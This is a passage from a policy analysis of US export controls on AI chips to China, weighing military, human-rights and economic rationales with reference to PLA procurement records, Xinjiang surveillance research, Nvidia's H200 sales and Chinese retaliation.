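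PLA units also ask for American chips directly. In May 2025 a research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States had banned from sale to China, to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, so at least some units were willing to take the security risk of using it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of that risk. Many of the tenders require domestic technology, which partly supports his argument.

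In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) traced a network of 374 companies through more than 3,800 military and government records. Military buyers turned to shell companies and rented computing, and some records concealed American chips by describing the servers that contained them as domestic. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of these requests were for the restricted A100 or A800. These records don't show whether the chips arrived. A tender for a banned chip shows that a unit wanted it and thought a supplier might find one, which is weaker evidence than the word "procuring" in Costello's title suggests.

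AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), another Reuters report, provides firmer evidence of delivery, in this case to Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles. The university's management school paid 874,700 yuan (roughly $130,000) for two H200s in October 2026. Its cybersecurity school had earlier rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months to adapt and train AI models. The university has been on the Entity List since 2001.

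### Can a ban keep out a few hundred chips?

These figures also support the main objection to using commercial export controls for a military purpose. Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers. If the PLA obtained one in ten thousand of the 4.6 million AI chips that Harithas expected China to have by the end of 2025, it would have 460, enough for nearly thirty orders of that size. In 2026 Reuters found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips. A government that can't prevent leaks on that scale has little chance of keeping two servers from a military laboratory.

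Many weapons don't need advanced chips. One commenter on the first rule told BIS that Chinese military systems mostly used older chips made in China. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons but said hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons were different. BIS's reply shows that advanced chips have military value, but not that the PLA needs many of them. An institute at Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $55,000 for access to at least 24 A100s to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations of the kind used to design aircraft and missiles.

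Supporters' better argument for the controls concerns chips that the PLA never acquires. If the PLA's direct purchases were the only problem, a ban covering millions of commercial chips would be a very expensive way to hinder it slightly.

As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, not the government. Many were trained on American-designed chips, and the PLA adapts the models for its own use. A control that slows DeepSeek or Alibaba should therefore slow the military too. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are much harder to gather secretly than the chips in two servers.

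The military value of export controls depends on how quickly Chinese laboratories can catch up despite them. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) writes that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and that this open system helps them stay close to the frontier with limited compute. Export controls can delay the next model, perhaps by months, but they can't withdraw one that anyone can already download. A delay of a few months may not matter much to a PLA unit that is still experimenting. The sixteen H100s were for models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest Chinese models of the time.

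Another argument for limiting the quantity of chips concerns inference. A prototype may run on one server, but software that reads every sensor feed, advises commanders at every level and coordinates thousands of drones would need a great deal of compute. The requests that Probasco and colleagues collected point toward such uses, although their small budgets suggest that the PLA hadn't reached that stage by the end of 2024. Some of the work would run on small chips inside the drones, and these chips fall below the American thresholds. In a war, the mobilisation law might let the government take over commercial data centres. The total number of advanced chips in the country would then matter more than the number the PLA owned in peacetime. The argument is serious, but it rests on a forecast about how a war would be fought.

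The argument is strongest for cyber operations. As the best models got better at finding software flaws during 2026, hackers used AI more. A small difference in quality can matter a great deal, because a model that finds a flaw before defenders do can break into a system that an older model can't. An attacker may also need only a few copies of the model. Withholding two servers from a cyber unit would achieve little, but delaying its access to a better model could give defenders time to repair their systems. The tender from Anhui shows that at least one PLA unit wanted to use commercial models in this way, but McFaul and Bresnick say that public records reveal little about what the PLA can do.

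### Blacklisting buyers or limiting chips

The United States could try to keep chips from military users while letting other Chinese customers buy them. This would cost American companies less, leave most Chinese civilians unaffected and be easier for allies to support. Such controls work reasonably well for a product with few buyers and an obvious military use, but AI chips are small, easy to resell and useful to almost everyone.

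Northwestern Polytechnical got its two H200s from a little-known Chinese company, and rented others without taking possession of them. The American government could blacklist that supplier, but another could take its place. CSET compared blacklisting suppliers to "whack-a-mole" in 2022, when it had found only seven. Four years later Costello's network had 374 companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations for a year, and the suspension will end on 9 November 2026 unless it is extended.

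The H200 rule of January 2026 relies heavily on exporters and buyers to keep military users out. Even if everyone obeys, the rule leaves open the most important route to military use. A Chinese laboratory can train a model on licensed H200s and publish it, and the PLA can then download it without any blacklisted organisation buying or renting a chip.

A control on all chips above a threshold avoids having to identify the buyer, because the licence requirement applies to the whole country. In 2022, CSET recommended controls based on the features of high-end chips, a few months before BIS adopted them. It didn't recommend a complete embargo because it thought one would alienate partners and endanger the American chip industry. It also said that thresholds would work only if allies joined in, especially Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the chips.

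The record since then shows that a country-wide control can make it harder for the PLA to obtain AI chips without stopping it entirely. WireScreen, which published Costello's study, found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, yet the A100 appeared in 177 records, more than any other model. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the Pentagon's 2025 report also concluded that the PLA relied on smuggling networks for restricted AI chips.

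The drawback of a country-wide control is that it treats a hospital like a missile laboratory. Bresnick makes a similar point about sanctions and research ties in general in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, where he says there is momentum behind "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". Broad chip controls have a better justification than ease, but only where civilian use and military benefit can't be separated. The two are hardest to separate in the training of large models.

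### How broad a control the military reason supports

Even if China is focused on applications, its armed forces will be among the users, so the military reason for export controls still applies. It supports a country-wide control on chips that can be gathered in large numbers to train leading models, including the H200, and on renting the same chips abroad. Blacklists alone are too narrow. A limit of half of American shipments is too generous, because it could let in hundreds of thousands of chips when tens of thousands are enough to train a powerful model.

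The case is weaker for chips that are mainly useful for inference, such as the H20. If China focuses on applications, most of these chips would run civilian services, and the PLA could probably get the few it needs for experiments under any export rules. China might requisition civilian chips in wartime, which justifies some limit on the total number exported but not a complete ban. China can make less powerful chips itself or buy them elsewhere, so for those the military argument supports little beyond restrictions on known military buyers.

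## Limiting surveillance and human-rights abuses

Three years before the first AI chip rule, the United States restricted sales to police forces in Xinjiang, in western China, because they were using technology to repress the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2021) cites estimates that the authorities had arbitrarily detained between 1 million and 1.8 million people in Xinjiang since 2017. Police chose many of them with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a computer system that combined records of people's movements, contacts and habits. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that the platform flagged one pharmacist for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, and that in a single week of 2017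 it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, most of whom police detained.

### The 2019 listings and what followed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) restricted 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including the regional Public Security Bureau and a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

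BIS needed "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that each organisation was involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or posed a significant risk of becoming involved. It did not have to prove in court that any of them had broken a law, or that an American product had contributed to an abuse. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

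A listing restricts far more goods than the chip rules do, but it applies to far fewer buyers. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed organisation anything subject to American export regulations, even an ordinary hard drive, and BIS presumes denial for all but a few categories, such as protective equipment. Exporters can usually sell the same hard drive to an unlisted Chinese police force without a licence.

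A Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, challenged the government's power to list organisations over human rights. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that such listings fell "comfortably within" the law, as quoted in the Federal Register (2023) notice that settled the policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS then added the protection of human rights to its listing criteria and listed five more companies from Xinjiang. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it already considered human rights when reviewing almost all licence applications.

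In December 2021, the U.S. Department of the Treasury also barred Americans from trading SenseTime's shares, announcing the ban in *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*. A SenseTime subsidiary had developed software to determine people's ethnicity, and had boasted in patent applications that it could recognise Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. SenseTime was preparing to sell $768 million of shares in Hong Kong at the time, and the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses* reported an apparent delay. SenseTime completed the sale before the end of the month. Within a week of the ban, the Treasury extended it to eight more companies, including Megvii and Yitu. Such a ban can make it harder for a company to raise money, but it doesn't restrict the company's access to chips.

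On the day of the SenseTime ban, the United States launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative with Australia, Denmark and Norway. Twenty-three other governments had endorsed its voluntary code by March 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023).

Human rights have had much less influence on chip policy under the current administration, and BIS left them out of its explanation of the H200 rule. The November 2026 rule exempts social media companies, which is odd from a human-rights point of view because such companies carry out much of China's censorship.

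### Stopping abuse, avoiding complicity and slowing exports

The human-rights reason combines three aims, and a control can achieve one while failing at the others. A government may want to stop a particular abuse, such as the detentions in Xinjiang, but a control can do that only if the police can't find an adequate substitute for the restricted technology. It may want to keep its own companies from taking part, which can be worth doing even if a Chinese supplier immediately replaces them. Or it may want to slow the spread of Chinese surveillance systems to other countries, which requires limiting what Chinese companies can build as well as stopping American sales to the police.

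Kang's evidence that American companies took part comes from tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases, thousands of purchase records and more than 100 interviews. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the main national policing system. Landasoft, a Shanghai company, sold IBM's i2 analysis software to Chinese police and later copied it to build the software behind Xinjiang's platform. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras. IBM said it had followed all export laws and cut ties with Landasoft in 2014.

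According to the Treasury, a subsidiary of the Chinese supercomputer maker Dawning built a computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, that the authorities use for surveillance and predictive policing. *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that the centre ran on Intel and Nvidia chips.

The listings made American companies less complicit. Kang found that the flow of their technology slowed considerably from 2019, and that Nvidia and Intel worked with the three surveillance companies only until the sanctions. But the surveillance continued. Chinese companies built on the American products and in some cases replaced them. More than two years after the listings, the Treasury wrote that the tracking of minorities continued, and described Megvii and Yitu as suppliers to foreign customers.

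The listings also missed most of China's police. In the eastern province of Jiangsu, officers have surrounded a farming family's home with more than a dozen cameras because the family keeps trying to petition Beijing about its land. Kang found that Intel and Nvidia chips process data for the police systems that track the family. None of the police bodies that BIS listed in 2019 was in Jiangsu. Congress banned sales of police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but the ban doesn't cover general-purpose computers.

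### Unrest, police contracts and AI companies

It is hard to measure whether surveillance AI strengthens an authoritarian government, because officials tend to buy it where they expect trouble. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for facial recognition. It compares 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which include 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies.

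When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, public-security purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This could be because fast-changing places have both more protests and more money for technology, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest predicted by local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it is unlikely to affect a police department's AI budget in any other way. Measured this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

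They used the weather again to test whether the technology reduced unrest. If it did, weather that usually favours protest should lead to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras had no such effect without AI, and neither did AI bought by bodies outside public security, such as schools and hospitals. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

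The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after its first public-security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products (an increase of nearly half), some of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues present evidence that AI contributes to China's political stability and that repression contributes to its AI industry, but they do not conclude that either is the main factor.

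This makes it difficult to separate surveillance companies from commercial ones. If the United States restricts a company because of its police work, it also restricts the company's software for shops, but if it doesn't, commercial sales can help pay for products the police will use. The study's data end before the chip controls began, so they can't show whether a shortage of chips would weaken the cycle.

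Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, and more likely to get it from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this doesn't prove that Chinese cameras caused the decline, because a ruler who is tightening control may both buy cameras and weaken the courts.

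Chinese exports of surveillance technology can also improve the systems used in China. In 2018 the Chinese company Cloudwalk agreed to install a mass surveillance network in Zimbabwe. Under the agreement, Zimbabwe's government had to send China images that Cloudwalk could use to train its software to recognise people with different skin tones.

### Does surveillance need the fastest chips?

Xinjiang's surveillance platform was flagging thousands of people a week in 2017, five years before the chip controls. Nvidia's fastest chip that year, the V100, had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,000, less than half the 2023 export-control threshold. Facial recognition doesn't need much computing power. A typical model has tens of millions of parameters, compared with billions for a large language model, and can run on a cheap chip inside the camera. Engineers who had worked on Xinjiang's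 systems told Kang that officials there favoured Chinese hardware but couldn't replace the foreign software.

The system also did great harm even though it was inaccurate. Cameras often misidentified people, and Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people the software had wrongly rated as high-risk. But officers had heard that "computers cannot lie", and many followed the software out of fear.

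Newer surveillance uses of AI may need more computing power. A language model can judge what a message means, whereas older software searched for banned words, and it can summarise a person's file or describe what is happening in a video. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) recounts a case that OpenAI called "Peer Review", in which people used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. They also used it to draft promotional material about sending the tool's findings on protests abroad to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI banned the accounts. Chip controls would not have stopped these users, because they were using an American company's model on that company's computers.

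The number of chips needed for surveillance depends on its type, and a rough calculation shows that monitoring text messages takes few. Suppose a censor uses a model with 30 billion parameters, which needs about 60 billion operations to process a fragment of text about the length of a short word. A billion messages of 50 fragments each would take 3 × 10²¹ operations. An H200 running at a third of its rated speed does nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so about 100 of them could process a billion messages a day. Chinese police could get that many under almost any export rule.

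Video surveillance needs far more chips than text censorship. Kang cites analysts who think China has one camera for every two people, or about 700 million. If the same model looked at one picture a minute from each camera, and each picture took as much work as 250 fragments of text, the police would need more than 500,000 H200s. They would need far fewer if they used smaller models or watched only some of the cameras. Still, a limit on the total number of chips in China could hold back this kind of surveillance, though it would hardly affect text censorship.

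Even then, a shortage would probably not affect the police first. In Beraja and colleagues' data, local governments bought more AI when they felt threatened. A government that cares so much about political control is likely to give scarce chips to the police before hospitals.

### The charge of pretext

One objection is that Washington raises human rights only when that helps it compete with China. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it respects citizens' privacy and targets no ethnic group, and called the United States "a true surveillance state". Evidence of mass detention contradicts its claims about itself, but the charge that Washington is inconsistent is harder to dismiss. In a follow-up investigation, the Associated Press found that five Republican and Democratic administrations had allowed or even helped American firms to sell technology to Chinese police and surveillance companies.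 JD Supra reports that the current administration lets Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for a 25% fee.

Supporters of the listings can reply that BIS was citing human-rights abuses in its Entity List notices by 2012, long before AI became a major source of rivalry. The March 2023 notice also covered Nicaragua's national police and suppliers to Burma's armed forces, and neither country is competing with the United States in AI.

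The reply is convincing for the listings, which cost American companies relatively little. The objection is stronger against the chip thresholds, where human rights look more like an additional argument than the reason for the rules' design. BIS named repression as one of the reasons for its 2022 and 2023 rules, but the chips it controlled were much faster than those Xinjiang's police had relied on. If surveillance had been the main concern, a rule covering police customers and the software they use would have made more sense.

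### Which controls an application-focused China would justify

If China mainly wants to apply AI, the human-rights reason for export controls becomes more important, because policing and censorship are among the applications. The same programmes can serve both ordinary city management and political control. Beraja and colleagues counted contracts from both the police and "smart city" offices as public-security contracts. These applications don't require AGI, or even the best current model, so Beijing could build a more effective surveillance state even if it lost interest in frontier AI.

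For the same reason, slowing China's progress at the frontier would do little to prevent these abuses. Human-rights concerns best support controls on particular customers and uses, regardless of chip speed. The United States could extend the Xinjiang listings to police and state-security bodies throughout China and to the companies that equip them. It could also restrict software updates, maintenance and cloud services. Kang found that contracts to maintain older American software and equipment were still widespread in Chinese policing, often through third parties.

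Resellers would evade some of these controls, as they already do to supply the PLA with chips. Evasion matters more if the aim is to stop abuse than if it is to avoid complicity, since a company deceived by a reseller is much less responsible than one that advertises to the police. American listings can do even less about Chinese exports that contain few American parts, so the United States would need the cooperation of the countries that buy them. The researchers' summary of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* recommends regulating AI products that cause harm across borders, which differs from restricting the chips that many products share.

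The possible effect on video surveillance is a modest reason to limit the total number of chips that China can buy. It isn't enough to justify a country-wide ban on chips like the H200, because a ban would deprive hospitals and factories of computing power while the police kept most of what they needed.

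## Keeping an economic advantage, by withholding chips or by selling them

American officials have argued both for withholding AI chips from China and for selling them there as ways to keep an economic advantage. They used to deny having that aim. In April 2023 Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said that Washington did not design its security measures to give the United States an economic edge over China. Technological leadership has since become the stated purpose of the H200 rule. Supporters and opponents of selling chips both say they are protecting that leadership.

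Both sides want American companies to earn most of the money from AI, and they want the rest of the world to build on American technology. They disagree about which product matters most. People who favour selling chips want other countries to use American chips, while those who favour withholding them regard chips as a scarce input and want American companies to spread the AI services that run on them.

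### How scarce chips could win customers for American companies

A Chinese cloud company with too few chips to run models for all its customers has to raise prices, limit how much each customer can use, or turn some away. A bank in Brazil that can't get reliable service from Alibaba may sign with Google instead. Its engineers then build the bank's software around Google's models, so switching later would mean rewriting and retesting it. If enough customers make the same choice, other companies write their tools for American models too, and American technical standards become the usual ones. A chip shortage of a few years could therefore benefit American companies for much longer.

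A chip also earns its maker one payment but can earn its owner money for years. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $30,000 and brings in $100,000 from foreign customers over its life. If Nvidia sells it to a Chinese cloud company, the United States earns $30,000 from abroad. If an American cloud company buys it and wins the same customers, the United States earns $100,000, less the cost of running the chip. The comparison works only if American companies win those customers. It also depends on whether factories could have made a second chip, because Nvidia could then have supplied both companies.

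Some evidence supports the first step of this argument, that the controls hold Chinese companies back. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. But scarce chips have not kept Chinese companies out of foreign markets. The same report says that Chinese models have gained ground abroad since early 2025 because they are cheap and improving.

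A company in Brazil can download many Chinese models and run them on its own computers, which may well contain Nvidia chips, so the Chinese developer needs no chips to serve it. The developer earns little directly from a free download, and withholding chips from China could still leave most of the income from AI services with American companies. But withholding chips does much less to stop Chinese models from becoming the ones that foreign programmers know best.

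### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the United States should compete for Chinese customers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him saying in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". Huang resigned in November 2026, but Nvidia reinstated him on the 23rd. Commerce Secretary Lutnick and David Sacks, at the White House, made much the same case within the government. When H20 sales resumed, Lutnick said the United States was offering China only its fourth-best chip and wanted to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

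The supposed addiction is to Nvidia's software. Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, a programming system that lets programmers divide a calculation among a chip's thousands of small processing units and control when each one fetches data. Nvidia also supplies ready-made code for common operations, tuned to each of its chips. Most AI developers never write CUDA code themselves, but use a more general tool such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's code in the background.

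Huawei's chips need different software from Nvidia's. Developers can often move an ordinary PyTorch program to them with moderate effort, but developers of the largest models write some of their own code to get the most out of each chip. They have to rewrite that code and find out why training runs on thousands of unfamiliar chips keep failing. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, but still used Huawei's for inference.

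That episode suggests that Chinese developers depend on Nvidia much more for training models than for running them. If so, a China that mostly wanted to apply AI would depend less on Nvidia, because more of its computing would go to running finished models.

The best reason for selling chips to China is that withholding them could help Huawei win customers in other countries. Huang has said that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. When they use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, they find its faults and write tools that make it more useful to everyone. If they have to use Huawei's system, Huawei gets those improvements, along with the money from selling the chips. It could eventually offer the Gulf states or Southeast Asia a cheap chip with mature software, and compete with Nvidia in markets that the American controls were meant to secure. Sacks made a narrower version of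 this argument, that Washington should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market.

The argument for selling works only if Huawei is short of customers. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, an H200 sold to Alibaba takes no business from it and adds to China's compute. The argument therefore depends heavily on the growth of Chinese chipmakers, which a later section examines.

Supporters of sales also say that Chinese revenue pays for American research. This argument was reasonable when China provided a large share of Nvidia's income, but it is weak now because Nvidia can fund its research without Chinese customers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its operating expenses, which include all its research, were $9.2 billion, and it paid shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks.

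### Beijing limits what its companies can buy

Selling chips can make China dependent on them only if China buys them, and since January 2026 Beijing has done more than Washington to keep H200s out. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. China began to admit them case by case in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

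AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who was running the company while Huang was away, did not explain why or say whether sales would resume. The article also reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

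Washington still permits H200 sales to China. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he attributes the "paucity of orders" to China's attempt to build its own chips, and estimates that China is "probably many years behind".

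On this record, Huang is probably right that Nvidia would win many customers in an open Chinese market, since Beijing would have no need to restrict H200s if Chinese companies preferred Huawei's chips. But the market isn't open, and American policy alone can't open it. Beijing can let in enough chips to relieve its companies' most urgent shortages and reserve the remaining demand for domestic suppliers. China then gets more compute without becoming much more dependent on American chips, which is close to the worst outcome for someone who favours selling.

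Supporters of sales can fairly reply that Washington made Beijing cautious. After the reversals over the H20 in 2025, no sensible buyer would rely on American supply. Steady sales from 2022 might have kept Chinese developers using Nvidia chips, but it is too late to try that now.

### What the controls have cost Nvidia

In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, or 13% of its revenue. The licence requirement for the H20 in April 2025 led the company to write off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. By October 2025, Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

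Nvidia kept growing despite these large losses. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion, more than double the year before. The $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China was about 2% of that.

Nvidia's lost sales in China also overstate the cost to the United States. American and European companies can use an H200, so when factory capacity limits how many chips Nvidia can sell, refusing a Chinese order mostly changes who gets the chip. The H20 is different because Nvidia designed it for China and had few other buyers when the government stopped the sales. The long-term cost could be greater if Chinese customers leave for good and Huawei later competes with Nvidia elsewhere, but quarterly accounts can't show that yet.

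### Chips as a bargaining counter

The Trump administration has also used chips to obtain money and concessions. In August 2025 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, including the H20. For the H200 the share rose to 25% and became an import tariff, which the government collects by routing the chips through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. This avoids a legal difficulty, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the $2.4 billion of sales would have brought the government about $600 million.

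Controls have also featured in trade talks. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the resumption of H20 sales to China was part of a deal under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. That November, the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted organisations, and China suspended rare-earth restrictions it had announced a month earlier. New controls can also help in negotiations. AsiaOne notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before high-level meetings with China, and BIS released the November 2026 rule three days before Trump met Xi.

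If China mainly wants chips for commercial uses, there is a good case for allowing their sale in exchange for magnets that American factories need. The United States would be giving up something of mostly economic value for an economic benefit, as governments do in trade negotiations. The case is much weaker if the same chips could train models that help China's armed forces break into networks, because getting magnets would not reduce that danger.

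Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) faults both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or trade, and argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers evade the controls, and developers such as DeepSeek find ways to do more with less computing power. Success in AI also depends on how quickly companies can bring models into wide use, and small models that need few advanced chips are often good enough.

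But if American chips are becoming less valuable to China, that could be a reason to trade them soon, while Beijing will still give something in return. Chatham House is more persuasive about the effect on allies. Chip-industry companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan make investments that take years to pay off. They can't easily plan around an American policy that was restrictive in January 2025 and had broadly loosened by January 2026, while members of Congress tried to tighten it again.

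The United States has also probably not gained much lately by bargaining with chips. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump got little from three meetings with Xi that year. Beijing was willing to leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests that it would not concede much to get more of them.

### Why putting a price on a security control weakens it

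When Washington says that a chip is too dangerous to export, Nvidia loses sales and allied companies have to give up Chinese customers. They have more reason to accept these losses if they think the danger is real. A payment of 25% does not make a chip less useful to a missile laboratory, so when Washington accepts the payment, an ally can reasonably conclude either that the danger was small or that the government cares more about the money.

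Defenders of the H200 policy can say that the government routinely weighs security against other interests, and that the rule has safeguards such as quantity limits and customer checks. That would be a good answer if officials decided which sales were safe before charging for them. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If that is right, political pressure for sales affected the reviews that were supposed to ensure the sales were safe.

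Congress has begun to ask similar questions. When Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the controls. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

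Bargaining also affects what Beijing expects. If China cuts off a mineral and Washington responds by easing a chip control, China has a reason to cut off minerals again. China would have less reason to try this if U.S. officials firmly refused to discuss the control.

### Chinese retaliation

China has used its own export controls repeatedly since the chip rules began. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips and in military electronics. It produces nearly all the world's refined gallium. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced another large set of chip controls, China banned exports of both metals to American buyers. It suspended the ban under the truce of November 2025.

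China's restrictions on rare earths did more damage. These metals are used in many products, including the strong magnets in car motors. In April 2025 China began to require licences for several of them, and Ganglani (2026) writes in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. The chip controls were only part of the reason for the restrictions, because Trump had announced very high tariffs on Chinese goods two days earlier. Still, China had shown that it could harm industries far beyond chips. The truce that paused some of the restrictions runs until 10 January 2027, and analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new American chip rule among the things that could strain it.

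In October 2026 China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the draft would ban exports of the core technology in large models trained on sensitive national data and in AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. The draft also covers methods for designing some advanced AI chips.

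This may not have been retaliation. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, and the commerce ministry said one of its concerns was the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The draft would also do little immediate harm to American companies, because it exempts technology that is already public.

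Other exemptions in the draft relate more directly to economic competition. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, and Chinese companies running their own data centres abroad would get simpler licensing. Beijing seems to want the world to use Chinese AI while it keeps the most valuable technology at home. American officials also have to decide which chips and models to make available abroad and which to withhold, and they have not agreed.

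### What a contest over applications changes

The economic reason matters more if China is focused on applying AI than if it is racing toward AGI. If a race to AGI would decide everything, a few billion dollars of chip sales would hardly matter. In a contest to apply AI, those sales and the markets around them are much of what the United States and China are competing for. The country whose companies put AI into more banks, factories and hospitals earns more from it, and its own economy may become more productive.

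Wanting to keep an economic advantage doesn't by itself mean the United States should withhold chips. A chip shortage would fairly directly limit how much AI China could deploy at home and sell abroad. But a China focused on applications would be a bigger and longer-term customer. A hospital that builds its systems around Nvidia's software may keep buying Nvidia's chips for many years, and selling to it is less dangerous than supplying a laboratory that wants to build superintelligence.

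American companies don't all have the same interest either. Nvidia gains when Alibaba buys its chips, while an American cloud company that competes with Alibaba may lose. American manufacturers could face stronger competition from Chinese factories that use AI well, though the manufacturers' customers could benefit from lower prices. A government has more reason to sell if it mainly wants the country to be richer. If it wants the country to stay ahead of China, it might accept some loss of income as long as China lost more. That policy is harder to justify to allies whose companies would share the loss.

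Better evidence could settle much of the disagreement between sellers and withholders:

- If Huawei cuts its prices or has unsold chips when H200s enter China, Nvidia's sales are taking customers from it. If Huawei still sells everything it makes, they are only adding to China's compute.
- Chinese companies that have both kinds of chip could keep writing new software for Nvidia's first, or they could treat H200s as a temporary supply while they move to Huawei. Selling creates lasting dependence only in the first case.
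- Withholding works commercially if Chinese cloud companies turn away foreign customers for lack of chips and those customers go to American companies. It does much less if they download Chinese models and run them elsewhere.

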